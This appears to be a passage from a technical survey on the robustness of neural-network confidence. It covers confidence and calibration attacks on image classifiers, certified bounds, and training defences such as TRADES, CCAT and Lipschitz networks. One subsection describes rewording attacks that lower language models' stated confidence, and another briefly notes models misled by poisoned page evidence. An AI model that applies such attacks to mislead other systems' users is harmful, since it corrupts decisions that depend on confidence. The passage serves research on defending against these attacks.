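| Training | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error | Accuracy under attack |
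|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.95% | 97.65% | 4.72% | 0.28% |
| Focal loss | 93.08% | 94.71% | 1.68% | 0.13% |
| Adversarial | 86.99% | 94.62% | 7.67% | 61.88% |
| Limited to L = 1 | 63.14% | 40.12% | 23.02% | 47.45% |
| Limited to L = 32 | 86.73% | 88.21% | 1.60% | 41.93% |
| LiST | 86.59% | 86.44% | 0.79% | 43.29% |

The adversarially trained network was about three points less confident than the ordinary one but six points less accurate, so it was more overconfident relative to its accuracy. This may explain part of the disagreement with Grabinski and colleagues, who measure overconfidence as the average confidence in wrong predictions. Focal loss, a training method meant to reduce overconfidence, gave good calibration but almost no resistance to attack.

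Stability can conflict with calibration, as it does in the networks with a limit L. With L = 1, the logits change so slowly that the network can't become confident enough, and its average confidence is 23 percentage points below its accuracy. Chiron and colleagues explain that a strict limit prevents the network from matching the true probabilities if these change sharply between similar images. Requiring smoothness at every input has the same effect, because it restricts how much the confidence can differ between a horse and a deer.

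Temperature scaling could raise the confidence of the L = 1 network after training. The best correction multiplies its logits by about 1.85. But a network trained with L = 1.85 would not be calibrated, because the limit also affects what it learns. In these experiments, the best fixed limit was about 32. LiST finds a suitable limit during training by dividing L by the fitted temperature after each pass through the data, until that temperature is close to 1.

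The largest comparison, *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), tested 326 ImageNet networks and found no significant correlation between adversarial robustness and calibration error. It measured robustness as accuracy under attack divided by ordinary accuracy. Its calibration error combines two measures, so the values are not comparable with the percentages above. The study also compared groups of networks with similar designs but different training.

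| Change from ordinary training | Networks per group | Robustness | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 11 | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.0056 → 0.0068 |
| Longer training with an improved recipe | 19 | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.0044 → 0.0030 |
| Pretraining without labels, then fine-tuning | 25 | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.0034 → 0.0045 |
| Joint training on images and text | 24 | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.0044 → 0.0337 |

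Two methods that raised robustness by similar amounts moved the calibration error in opposite directions, although the evidence for both changes is weak (p < 0.2). Only the sharp rise in calibration error for networks trained on images and text is significant at the 5% level. Hesse and colleagues point out that earlier studies used fewer and older networks, which can lead to contradictory findings. The 2022 study's finding that robust networks are better calibrated may therefore depend on which networks it tested.

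## Attacks that change confidence but not the label

An ordinary adversarial attack looks for a small change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it. A confidence attack looks for a change within the same size limit that keeps the label but changes the confidence as much as possible. The images it finds can be counterexamples to strong robustness or smoothness, but not to standard robustness.

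### The objective

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, state the goal as an optimization problem. Let t be the network's label for the seed input x*. To lower the confidence, the attacker looks for the image x that minimizes

Conf(x, t) − (the highest confidence in any other class), subject to ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε and N̂(x) = t

To raise it, the attacker maximizes Conf(x, t) under the same two conditions.

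A large enough drop in confidence can violate both strong robustness and smoothness, while a rise can violate only smoothness. With two classes, the predicted label always has at least 50% confidence, so an attack that doesn't change the label can't violate strong robustness if τ2 is below 50.

An ordinary attack has to push the image across the boundary between two classes. A confidence attack only has to move the image towards the boundary or away from it, so a smaller change can be enough. It is also harder to notice because it leaves the network's accuracy unchanged. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) gives the example of a lender that grants loans to the applicants its network is most confident will repay. If the lender monitors the network's accuracy for signs of an attack, it will not detect a confidence attack.

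### Wrong predictions ranked above right ones

Galil and El-Yaniv's attack lowers a network's confidence when its label is right and raises it when the label is wrong. In one of their examples, a network labels both a picture of a tank and a picture of binoculars "tank". It is more confident about the tank before the attack and about the binoculars afterwards.

They measured the damage by ranking predictions by confidence and finding the error rate among the most confident share, such as the top 20%. They then averaged this rate over every possible share. The table shows this average for EfficientNet-B0 on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, with ℓ∞ radii on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy was 77.67% in every case.

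| Radius | Attack built on other networks | Attack built on the network itself |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| 0.0005 | 7.9% | 29.2% |
| 0.005 | 18.5% | 55.3% |
| 0.05 | 30.1% | not reported |

The 55.3% is almost the worst possible result. A network that is wrong on 22.33% of photographs reaches the maximum, 55.8%, when it is more confident in every wrong prediction than in any right one. Averaging the outputs of ten networks hardly helped. The figure for the averaged outputs still rose from 6.3% to 51.1% at a radius of 0.005.

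That radius is about 1.3 brightness steps out of 255. The smallest radius in the table is an eighth of a step, which an ordinary image file can't store, so the attacker would have to alter the pixel values after the file is opened. The attacker also needs to know which predictions are right, but could make a good guess using another accurate classifier.

We can't tell from a ranking how far each confidence moved. A correct prediction at 81% and a wrong one at 79% swap places if the attack lowers the first and raises the second by just over one point each. We therefore can't use the results to count how many photographs violate smoothness at a given τ. The results are relevant to strong robustness only for photographs the network classified correctly, because the attack lowered the confidence only on those.

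### Calibration attacks

Obadinma and colleagues report the confidences themselves. They attacked two common designs, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer, on 500 test images from each of three datasets, including Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs. The ℓ∞ radius was 0.05, or about 13/255, and the attacker could see only the networks' outputs. Each cell gives the average confidence, then the expected calibration error, both in percent.

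| Network and images | Before | Confidence lowered | Confidence raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 91.6 / 5.2 | 46.5 / 54.0 | 99.6 / 12.4 |
| ResNet, Caltech-101 | 93.6 / 3.5 | 60.5 / 36.1 | 99.2 / 2.8 |
| ResNet, traffic signs | 98.0 / 1.9 | 59.1 / 39.6 | 99.8 / 2.9 |
| Transformer, CIFAR-100 | 88.2 / 6.4 | 40.4 / 57.2 | 97.4 / 4.3 |
| Transformer, Caltech-101 | 82.5 / 13.7 | 53.6 / 42.6 | 88.1 / 8.1 |
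| Transformer, traffic signs | 92.2 / 4.0 | 49.8 / 45.9 | 97.6 / 2.9 |

The averages set a minimum for the share of violations. On traffic signs, the ResNet's average confidence fell by 38.9 points. With 43 classes, a sign that keeps its label has at least 2.3% confidence, so no sign can lose more than 97.7 points. At least 33% of the signs must therefore have lost ten points or more, which violates smoothness with a τ of 10. For strong robustness with a τ1 of 90 and a τ2 of 80, the minimum is about 7%, because at most 20% of the signs can have started below 90%, and even the largest possible drops among those signs can't account for the whole drop in the average. The true shares are probably much higher, since both minimums assume that the affected signs lost as much confidence as they could.

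Raising confidence reduced calibration error in four of the six cases, because those networks had been underconfident. The Transformer's confidence on CIFAR-100 rose by 9.2 points on average while its calibration error fell from 6.4% to 4.3%, so an operator who monitored only calibration would see an improvement.

Lowering confidence was also easier than raising it. For CIFAR-100 images that started near 90%, the attack on the ResNet needed 8.5 queries on average to subtract ten points and 36.5 to add them. The softmax formula may explain the difference, since a fall from 90% to 80% changes the logarithm of the odds by 0.81, while a rise from 90% to 99% changes it by 2.40. Near 80%, the changes in the two directions are closer in size, and the attack needed 6.5 queries to lower the confidence and 9.8 to raise it.

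In these tests, the label stays the same on the altered image that the attack returns, but it may change elsewhere within the radius. Ordinary networks seldom keep their labels under a strong attack, so many of these images probably fail standard robustness too. The horse image whose confidence fell from 97.72% to 27.85% is better evidence that confidence can drop sharply even when standard robustness holds, because Afzal and colleagues report that its label stays the same throughout the region.

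In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024), Emde, Pinto and colleagues tested the two directions separately on ImageNet. They attacked a ResNet-50 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, again without changing any label. The table gives the calibration error, calculated with equal numbers of predictions in each bin.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
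|---|---|---|
| None | 3.70% | 9.03% |
| Lower confidence in the predicted class | 25.17% | 13.54% |
| Raise confidence in the predicted class | 23.72% | 0.91% |
| Lower confidence in the true class | 47.23% | 11.62% |

The second row is relevant to both properties, and the third is relevant only to smoothness. If this ResNet-50 was as accurate as the one Galil and El-Yaniv tested (76.01%), an error of 23.72% means the network's confidence had reached 100% on nearly every input. The last attack does the most damage to the ordinary network because it lowers confidence in correct predictions and tends to raise it in wrong ones.

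Existing tools gave little protection against these attacks. On CIFAR-100, Obadinma and colleagues tested a detector that had scored a perfect 100 at telling images altered by an ordinary attack from clean ones, where 50 is guessing. It scored 70.5 on attacks that lowered confidence and 52.3 on attacks that raised it. With temperature scaling, the ResNet had a calibration error of 3.4% on clean images, but their strongest attack raised the error to 64.3%.

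A correction that raises all low confidences into a narrow high range limited the error to 21.8%. Like a very low temperature, it makes the confidences look stable but hides justified uncertainty.

*The Confidence Trap* (2026) adapts both the confidence-lowering and confidence-raising attacks from image classifiers to graph neural networks, which classify items by their links to other items. The attacker changes these links.

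### Confidence that language models state in words

A language model can answer a multiple-choice question with a letter and a percentage for its confidence, such as "B, 80%". In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) tried to lower that percentage by rewording the question without changing its meaning. Their main tests used medical and general questions on Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, both now several generations old.

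Replacing words with synonyms lowered the stated confidence for 29.3% of questions, by an average of 18.5 points on those questions. Randomly substituting, swapping and deleting words affected 42.5% of questions, with an average fall of 17.6 points.

These attacks were allowed to change the answer, and they often did. The synonyms changed 22.2% of the answers that had been right, and the random edits changed 42.0%. The falls in confidence only loosely resemble failures of strong robustness, because reworded questions have no natural equivalent of ε and the model generates its confidence percentage as text instead of computing it with a softmax. Obadinma and Zhu also tried only to lower confidence, so their results don't show whether similar attacks could raise it.

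*Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) reports a different failure in models that choose an action after reading a page. When the page contained poisoned evidence, the models were right 36.60% of the time but had an average confidence of 75.99%. Raising the confidence threshold rejected more choices but did not reliably remove the wrong ones. Because the decision changes, this is closer to a failure of relaxed robustness than to a confidence-only attack.

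### What a failed attack leaves open

One counterexample is enough to refute either property, no matter how the attacker found it. But an attack tries only some of the inputs, so if it finds no counterexample, a better search still may. For example, at a radius of 0.005, the attack on EfficientNet-B0 that used other networks raised the average error rate to 18.5%, while the attack that used EfficientNet-B0 itself raised it to 55.3%. Obadinma and colleagues found a similar gap on CIFAR-100. Altered images designed for the Transformer lowered the ResNet's average confidence to 78.0%, while images designed for the ResNet lowered it to 46.5%.

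Attacks can even miss violations that are already known. A perfect search would do at least as much damage at a larger radius as at a smaller one. But in one of Galil and El-Yaniv's tests, on a network that estimates its confidence from ten partly random runs, the average error rate fell from 62.4% at a radius of 0.005 to 44.5% at 0.05.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes that detectors that look convincing against a fixed attack often fail once the attacker knows how they work. Ruling out every attack within a given radius of an input requires a proof.

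### Certified confidence through randomized smoothing

The verifiers described earlier prove properties of an existing network. Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier that adds random noise to the input many times and combines the network's answers. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes this as a noise-averaged classifier. Smoothness, in contrast, is a property that any classifier may have or lack at a seed input. A guarantee from randomized smoothing covers only the averaged classifier, so the original network may still be unstable. The guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong because the averages are estimated from random samples, as *Position* (2025) explains.

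The usual version counts votes for each label, so a noisy copy classified with 51% confidence counts as much as one with 99%. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, average the confidences instead. Let p be the average confidence in class t around the seed input, as a fraction, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. For every x within an ℓ2 distance of ε,

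Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) ≤ average confidence at x ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With an average of 95% and both σ and ε equal to 0.25, the confidence stays between 74.0% and 99.6%. The lower limit can prove strong robustness, and the two limits together can prove smoothness.

These limits hold for any original network, so every averaged classifier is smooth at a small enough radius. For a τ of 10 at any starting confidence, ε can be at most about a quarter of σ, or 0.063 when σ is 0.25. This radius is very small, since changing every number in a CIFAR-10 picture by one brightness step already gives an ℓ2 distance of 0.22. More noise extends the guarantee but makes the images harder to classify.

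Kumar and colleagues get a better lower limit by recording how the confidences are distributed. They choose levels s_1 < s_2 < … < s_n and find the share p_j of noisy copies with a confidence of at least s_j. With s_0 = 0, the limit is

average confidence at x ≥ sum over j of (s_j − s_(j−1)) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_j) − ε/σ)

Suppose half of the noisy copies get 90% and the other half almost 100%. The average is 95%, as before. All copies reach 0.9 and half reach practically 1, so with ε equal to σ the limit is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.159, or 91.6%. The average alone gives 74.0%. Sampling error reduces this advantage. With 100,000 noisy copies and a 0.1% chance of error, as in the team's experiments, the two limits become about 86% and 72%.

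Both limits are tight, meaning that some classifier's confidence does fall that far. In tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distribution-based limit certified clearly more images above a given confidence than the simpler one. The team tested only lower limits, so the experiments are relevant to strong robustness but not to rises in confidence. Kumar and colleagues warn that a certified confidence of 90% may still come from a badly calibrated network.

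### Certified calibration

Emde and colleagues use such limits to bound the calibration of a whole set of predictions under attack. They assume that no attack within the radius can change a label, and that each confidence has a known lower limit l and upper limit u, both expressed as fractions.

Their first bound is on a version of the Brier score that uses only the predicted class. A right prediction with confidence z contributes (1 − z)², and a wrong one contributes z². In the worst case, every right prediction has its lower limit l as its confidence and every wrong one has its upper limit u, so the bound is the average over all predictions of (1 − l)² for right ones and u² for wrong ones. For example, a right prediction at 90% that an attack could lower to 80% contributes 0.04 instead of 0.01. The bound is exact for the given limits. On ImageNet, with an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, it was about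 twice the unattacked score for networks averaged over little noise, and less than 50% above it for networks averaged over more noise.

The expected calibration error is harder to bound because a small drift can move a prediction into another bin. For example, the 60–80% bin might hold two predictions, a correct one at 75% confidence and a wrong one at 70%. Their average confidence is 72.5% and half are correct, so the error is 22.5 points. Lowering the first by five points and raising the second by five leaves the error unchanged. But if both rise by five points, the first enters the 80–100% bin. The gaps in the two bins are then 20 and 75 points, and the error is their average, 47.5 points. Smoothness with a small τ at every image therefore doesn't guarantee a small change in this measure.

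Emde and colleagues search over both the confidences and the assignment to bins. They tested adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10. For each radius, the table gives the lowest worst-case error among networks whose certified accuracy was close to the best. Certified accuracy is the share of images that a network labels correctly and whose label provably can't change within that radius.

| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Worst-case calibration error found |
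|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.90% |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.83% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.30% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.36% |

These errors are estimates, which Emde and colleagues call approximate certificates; only the Brier bound is guaranteed. An estimate may be too low if the search misses the worst combination. An earlier gradient-based method did miss it, sometimes by about 20 points. An estimate could also be too high, because the search allows every confidence to reach its limit, even if no real altered image would produce that value.

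## Training networks whose confidence is stable

A verifier can show that a network's confidence is unstable, but making it stable requires different training. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a number called the loss. The usual loss, the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, depends only on the unaltered images, so it does not limit how much the confidence changes on altered copies. The remedies either add a penalty to the loss or build the limit into the network's layers.

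### Turning a property into a loss

DL2, the system that Fischer and colleagues built, converts a logical condition into a loss that is zero when the condition holds and grows with the size of the violation. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) lists its rules. The condition a ≤ b becomes max(a − b, 0), "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Apart from exact ties, smoothness at a seed input then has the loss

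max(Conf(x, t) − (C + τ), 0) + max((C − τ) − Conf(x, t), 0)

If C is 95 and τ is 10, a copy with 90% confidence adds nothing to the loss, and a copy with 60% confidence adds 25. During training, an attack searches for a copy x with a high loss, and the next step changes the weights to reduce that loss.

Strong robustness contains an "or", which causes a problem. With τ2 at 50 or more, the label condition is redundant and the loss is

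max(τ2 − Conf(x, t), 0) × max(C − τ1, 0)

Suppose τ1 is 90, τ2 is 80, the original photograph has 95% confidence and a copy has 50%. The loss is (80 − 50) × (95 − 90) = 150. Raising the copy's confidence by one point lowers the loss by 5, but lowering the original's confidence by one point lowers it by 30. Training on this loss therefore mainly lowers the network's confidence on the original, which makes the photograph trivially safe. One way to avoid this is to use only the first factor, and only for photographs whose confidence is at least τ1.

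DL2 is one of several such translations. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) uses machine-checked proofs to compare seven of them, which also exposed errors in earlier proofs on paper. Some translations of "and" penalize only the worst violation, so reducing any other violation doesn't lower the penalty. DL2 adds the violations together, so reducing any of them lowers the penalty, but stating the same condition twice doubles its penalty.

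### The experiments of Casadio and colleagues

Casadio and colleagues tested whether such losses make properties easier to prove. They used two datasets, pictures of clothing and of German traffic signs, each with ten classes, and trained four networks on each. One was trained in the ordinary way, and the other three each added a loss, with a weight of 0.2, for strong classification robustness, output-distance robustness or Lipschitz robustness. Each network had one hidden layer of 30 units and an output layer of ten scores, clipped to between −100 and 100.

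The ℓ∞ radius was 0.1, or about 25 brightness steps. Output-distance robustness allowed each score to move by up to 10, and the Lipschitz constant was also 10. The table gives the percentage of 200 test images for which the verifier Marabou proved each property. "Correct label" means every copy gets the true class.

| Images | Extra loss | Correct label | Output-distance | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
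| Clothing | none | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Clothing | strong classification | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Clothing | output-distance | 2.0 | 65.8 | 0 |
| Clothing | Lipschitz | 34.0 | 100.0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | none | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | strong classification | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | output-distance | 3.0 | 24.0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | Lipschitz | 4.5 | 97.0 | 0 |

Casadio and colleagues conclude that it is best to train for a stronger property than the one to be proved, but their experiment can't separate the effect of the stronger property from the effect of a smaller tolerance. With a Lipschitz constant of 10 and a radius of 0.1, the scores may move by at most 1, a tenth of what the output-distance loss allowed. Training for output-distance robustness with a tolerance of 1 would have separated the two effects.

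The zeros in the last column may be partly due to the verifier's limits. Casadio and colleagues think it is not yet feasible to verify Lipschitz robustness with tools like Marabou, and a larger clothing classifier trained with the Lipschitz loss did resist attacks on that property.

The results of 100% and 97% are weak evidence about confidence, because the outputs were raw scores. If softmax were applied to these scores, a change of 10 in each could move a confidence from almost 100% to almost zero. The low figures for the correct label show that small changes in the scores did not guarantee stable decisions. Raw scores may also explain why the loss for strong classification robustness helped so little, since a class can score above the loss's threshold of 0.52 without being the predicted label.

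The extra losses reduce accuracy only slightly, if at all. In networks with 100 hidden units, the Lipschitz loss lowered accuracy from 88.2% to 86.6% on clothing images and raised it from 92.4% to 93.1% on traffic signs. Ordinary adversarial training lowered accuracy to 85.1% on clothing images and 83.5% on traffic signs.

### Penalties on changes in the predicted probabilities

Virtual adversarial training penalises changes in the softmax probabilities themselves. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, introduced it to make a network's predictions smooth around each training image. Write p(x) for the list of probabilities that the network gives the image x. The penalty at a training image x* is

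max over x with ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε of D(p(x*), p(x))

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one list of probabilities is from another:

D(p, q) = p_1 · ln(p_1/q_1) + … + p_m · ln(p_m/q_m)

D is zero if the lists are equal. For the photograph with logits 4, 1 and 0 and its copy with logits 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9, D is 0.68.

This divergence limits the confidence drift. By Pinsker's inequality, no class's probability can change by more than 100 · √(D/2) percentage points. For the photograph, this limit is 58.3 points, and the actual drift is 54.6. If D stays below 0.02 at every point within the radius, the network is smooth with a τ of 10.

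The penalty compares the network's own outputs and doesn't use the true class, so it also works on unlabelled images. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues give a fuller account in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017). They add the penalty's average over all images to the ordinary loss and report that training takes at most three times the usual computation. They aimed to improve accuracy on new images, especially when few training images have labels.

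TRADES, a method that Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) presented in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, uses a similar penalty to resist attacks. The two lines below give the loss at a training image x* with true class y, for ordinary adversarial training and for TRADES:

max over x of −ln p_y(x)

−ln p_y(x*) + (1/λ) · max over x of D(p(x*), p(x))

The penalty has weight 1/λ. Zhang and colleagues allow other measures of difference, and *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives the version with the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

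The second loss, TRADES, is closer to smoothness. Suppose the network is 60% confident that an image of a horse shows a horse, and between 60% and 99% confident on the altered copies. Adversarial training uses only the copy with the lowest confidence in the true class, so the rise to 99% does not increase the loss. TRADES penalises the rise as well as any fall. Adversarial training can still produce stable confidence, but only by pushing the confidence in the true class towards 100% on every copy.

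Both losses use an attack to estimate the maximum, so a low penalty on the training images does not prove that the network is smooth even around those images. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that TRADES can make a network look more robust than it is.

A larger penalty makes labels more stable but lowers accuracy. Zhang and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031, about 8/255.

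| Penalty weight 1/λ | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

On handwritten digits, the same increase in weight cost only a quarter of a percentage point, probably because the task is easier.

These figures concern labels. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) studied how adversarial training affects uncertainty. For each image, they estimated the range between the most and least certain predictions an attacker could obtain within the radius. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. In public networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, adversarial training narrowed this range without any defence designed for confidence. Emde and colleagues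 found a similar effect: their confidence-lowering attack did much less damage to an adversarially trained network than to an ordinary one.

According to Ledda and colleagues, adversarial training makes a network underconfident, meaning that it predicts more uncertainty than the data contain. However, the network that Chiron and colleagues trained this way was overconfident. In *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025) try to correct underconfidence by training on both the usual adversarial images and altered images on which the network is not confident enough.

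### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

A network's layers can guarantee stability, whereas a penalty only encourages it. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of work on networks whose Lipschitz constant L is known in advance. As in the networks that Chiron and colleagues studied, a top class that leads the runner-up by g stays on top within an ℓ2 radius of g / (√2 · L) around the input. Calculating this radius takes only one run of the network.

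The constant of a whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants. Ten layers with a constant of 1.2 each allow a total of 6.2, while ten layers with a constant of 1 allow only 1. Most designs therefore use layers that never increase distances. A layer that multiplies its input by an orthogonal matrix, such as a rotation, preserves distances exactly. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to obtain such matrices:

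- A penalty in the loss pulls the weights towards orthogonal matrices, but usually doesn't make them exactly orthogonal.
- A formula converts unrestricted numbers into an orthogonal matrix, and training adjusts those numbers.
- The training step itself moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

Knowing the Lipschitz constant L is of little use if the leads are small, so the loss must also penalize small leads. One choice is max(√2 · L · ε − lead of the true class, 0), which is zero once the lead is large enough to guarantee the correct label for every input within ε of the image.

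A large lead guarantees little robustness unless the Lipschitz constant L is small. In one comparison from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network gave a CIFAR-10 picture a lead of 10.2, which means at least 99.97% confidence, but a change of about 0.07 in ℓ2 distance removed the lead. A network with L = 1 was guaranteed to keep its label for the same picture under any change up to about 0.24.

These networks used to be small and inaccurate. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used the third method to train much larger ones. The table gives their results. Certified accuracy again counts only correct labels that have a guarantee at the stated radius.

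| Images | Parameters | Accuracy | ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 92.7% | 36/255 | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 92.7% | 108/255 | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | 63.6% | 36/255 | 55.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 36/255 | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 41.0% | 1 | 22.4% |

The two ImageNet rows come from separate networks, each trained for its own radius. The previous best certified accuracy at a radius of 1 in their comparison was 14.2%. These networks still lose a lot of accuracy on ImageNet, where the ordinary EfficientNet-B0 that Galil and El-Yaniv attacked was right 77.67% of the time. The radius of 36/255 is also small. A change of that size, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, shifts each value by about two-thirds of a brightness step.

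More training data helps, but the gains diminish. The CIFAR networks in the table also trained on images generated by another model. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy. Adversarial training, which gives no guarantee, has reached 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 with 300 million generated images and more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. The predicted ceiling in the same research is near 90%, and reaching it would take about 10^30 operations, roughly a billion times as many.

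Certified accuracy concerns labels, but the constant L also limits confidence. If the logits move by an ℓ2 distance of d, the logarithm of the odds for any class changes by at most √2 · d. The reasoning behind the earlier tanh bound then gives

confidence drift ≤ 100 · tanh(√2 · L · ε / 4) percentage points

With L = 1 and ε = 36/255, the bound on the change in confidence is 5.0 points. Every such network is therefore smooth at every input with a τ slightly above 5, and no verifier is needed to show this.

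The guarantee weakens quickly as L rises. At this radius, a τ of 10 requires an L of at most about 2. With the L of about 32 that gave Chiron and colleagues good calibration on CIFAR-10, the guarantee allows confidence to change by up to 92 points. Their underconfident network with L = 1 was stable largely because its confidence was low everywhere, so many of its decisions would be trivially safe at a τ1 of 57.5.

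Strong robustness is easier to achieve with a larger L. For a network with ten classes, L = 1 and a radius of 36/255, the label is guaranteed not to change if the top logit leads the next by more than 0.20, but guaranteeing a confidence above 80% requires a lead of 3.78. Multiplying all the logits by 32 also raises L to 32, and reduces the lead needed for 80% confidence to 0.31 on the original scale. Confident decisions can then have a guaranteed minimum confidence, though the confidence of doubtful ones may change by almost any amount.

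All these guarantees depend on calculating L correctly. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found errors in an existing program that calculates it. They took an ordinary digit network and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next. This leaves the outputs essentially unchanged, but the program then calculated a value of L that was far too small. It reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test digits were labelled correctly and that their labels were guaranteed not to change within an ℓ2 distance of 1.58. For 8,682 of the digits the program had certified, they found altered copies that the network labelled differently. They then wrote a replacement and proved its code correct with the program verifier Dafny, although the proof does not cover some rounding issues.

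### Teaching low confidence on attacked images

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, or CCAT, has the opposite aim. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, train a network to lose confidence as an attacker changes the image, so that a threshold can reject the result. During training, an attack looks for the copy with the highest confidence in any wrong class. If the change has size r, the network's target for the true class is

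100 · (w + (1 − w)/m) percent, where w = (1 − r/ε)^10

and every other class gets an equal share of the rest. The unaltered image has a target of 100%. For a CIFAR-10 picture with ε = 0.03, a single brightness step lowers the target to 32%, and at half the radius it is close to 10%, an even split among ten classes.

This supports relaxed robustness, which allows a wrong label if its confidence is low, but it contradicts strong robustness. A network that meets these targets would violate a τ2 of 80 after one brightness step and would also fail smoothness. This design explains the earlier finding by Chen and colleagues that, for nearly every digit, CCAT rejects at least one barely altered copy.

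Stutz and colleagues set each network's threshold so that it rejected at most 1% of the correctly classified unaltered images. They measured how often the network accepted an image it had misclassified. The table gives these error rates on CIFAR-10. In the first row, the networks rejected nothing. All the networks except the ordinary one trained only on ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.03.

| Change | Ordinary | Adversarial training | TRADES | CCAT |
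|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 16.6% | 15.2% | 10.1% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.03 | 100.0% | 62.7% | 43.5% | 68.4% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.06 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 81.0% | 92.4% |
| ℓ2 up to 2 | 100.0% | 98.4% | 70.9% | 52.2% |
| ℓ1 up to 24 | 100.0% | 98.4% | 96.9% | 58.8% |

CCAT lost less accuracy on unaltered images than the other two defences, and it was clearly better against the ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes, which were not used in training. Stutz and colleagues explain that a network can sensibly extend low confidence to unfamiliar images but cannot extend high confidence indefinitely. TRADES was much better against the kind of change used in training, but its network had about ten times as many weights. An operator who mainly fears confident errors may prefer CCAT, but one with few reviewers may not, because an attacker can cause almost any image to be referred to them.

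### Inputs near a boundary

Stable confidence is the wrong goal where the true class changes within the radius. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the true class alternates between negative and positive after every interval of length ε. If a classifier labels every unaltered input correctly, a change of at most ε can flip its label anywhere in that range. A classifier that always outputs "positive" is unaffected by such changes but is wrong half the time. As the penalty in TRADES grows, training moves from the first classifier towards the second.

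Stutz and colleagues study an even simpler case with two inputs exactly ε apart, one from class A and one from class B. Suppose 70% of the data are the first input and 30% the second. Each input is an altered copy of the other, so adversarial training uses both labels as targets at both inputs. The best compromise is to predict A with 70% confidence at both, which is wrong for 30% of the data. CCAT's target is the true label on the unaltered input and an even split between A and B on the altered copy. Averaging these targets, weighted by how often each occurs, gives 85% for A at the first input and 65% for B at the second, so both predictions are right.

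That accurate classifier fails strong robustness at both inputs for a τ1 of 57.5, and no training method could make it pass while keeping both decisions confident. Such conflicts seem uncommon in real pictures at small radii, since most of the label changes that Afzal, Gupta and colleagues checked by hand were real errors. At larger radii, more altered copies are likely to resemble another class, and a penalty for changing confidence then penalizes correct outputs.
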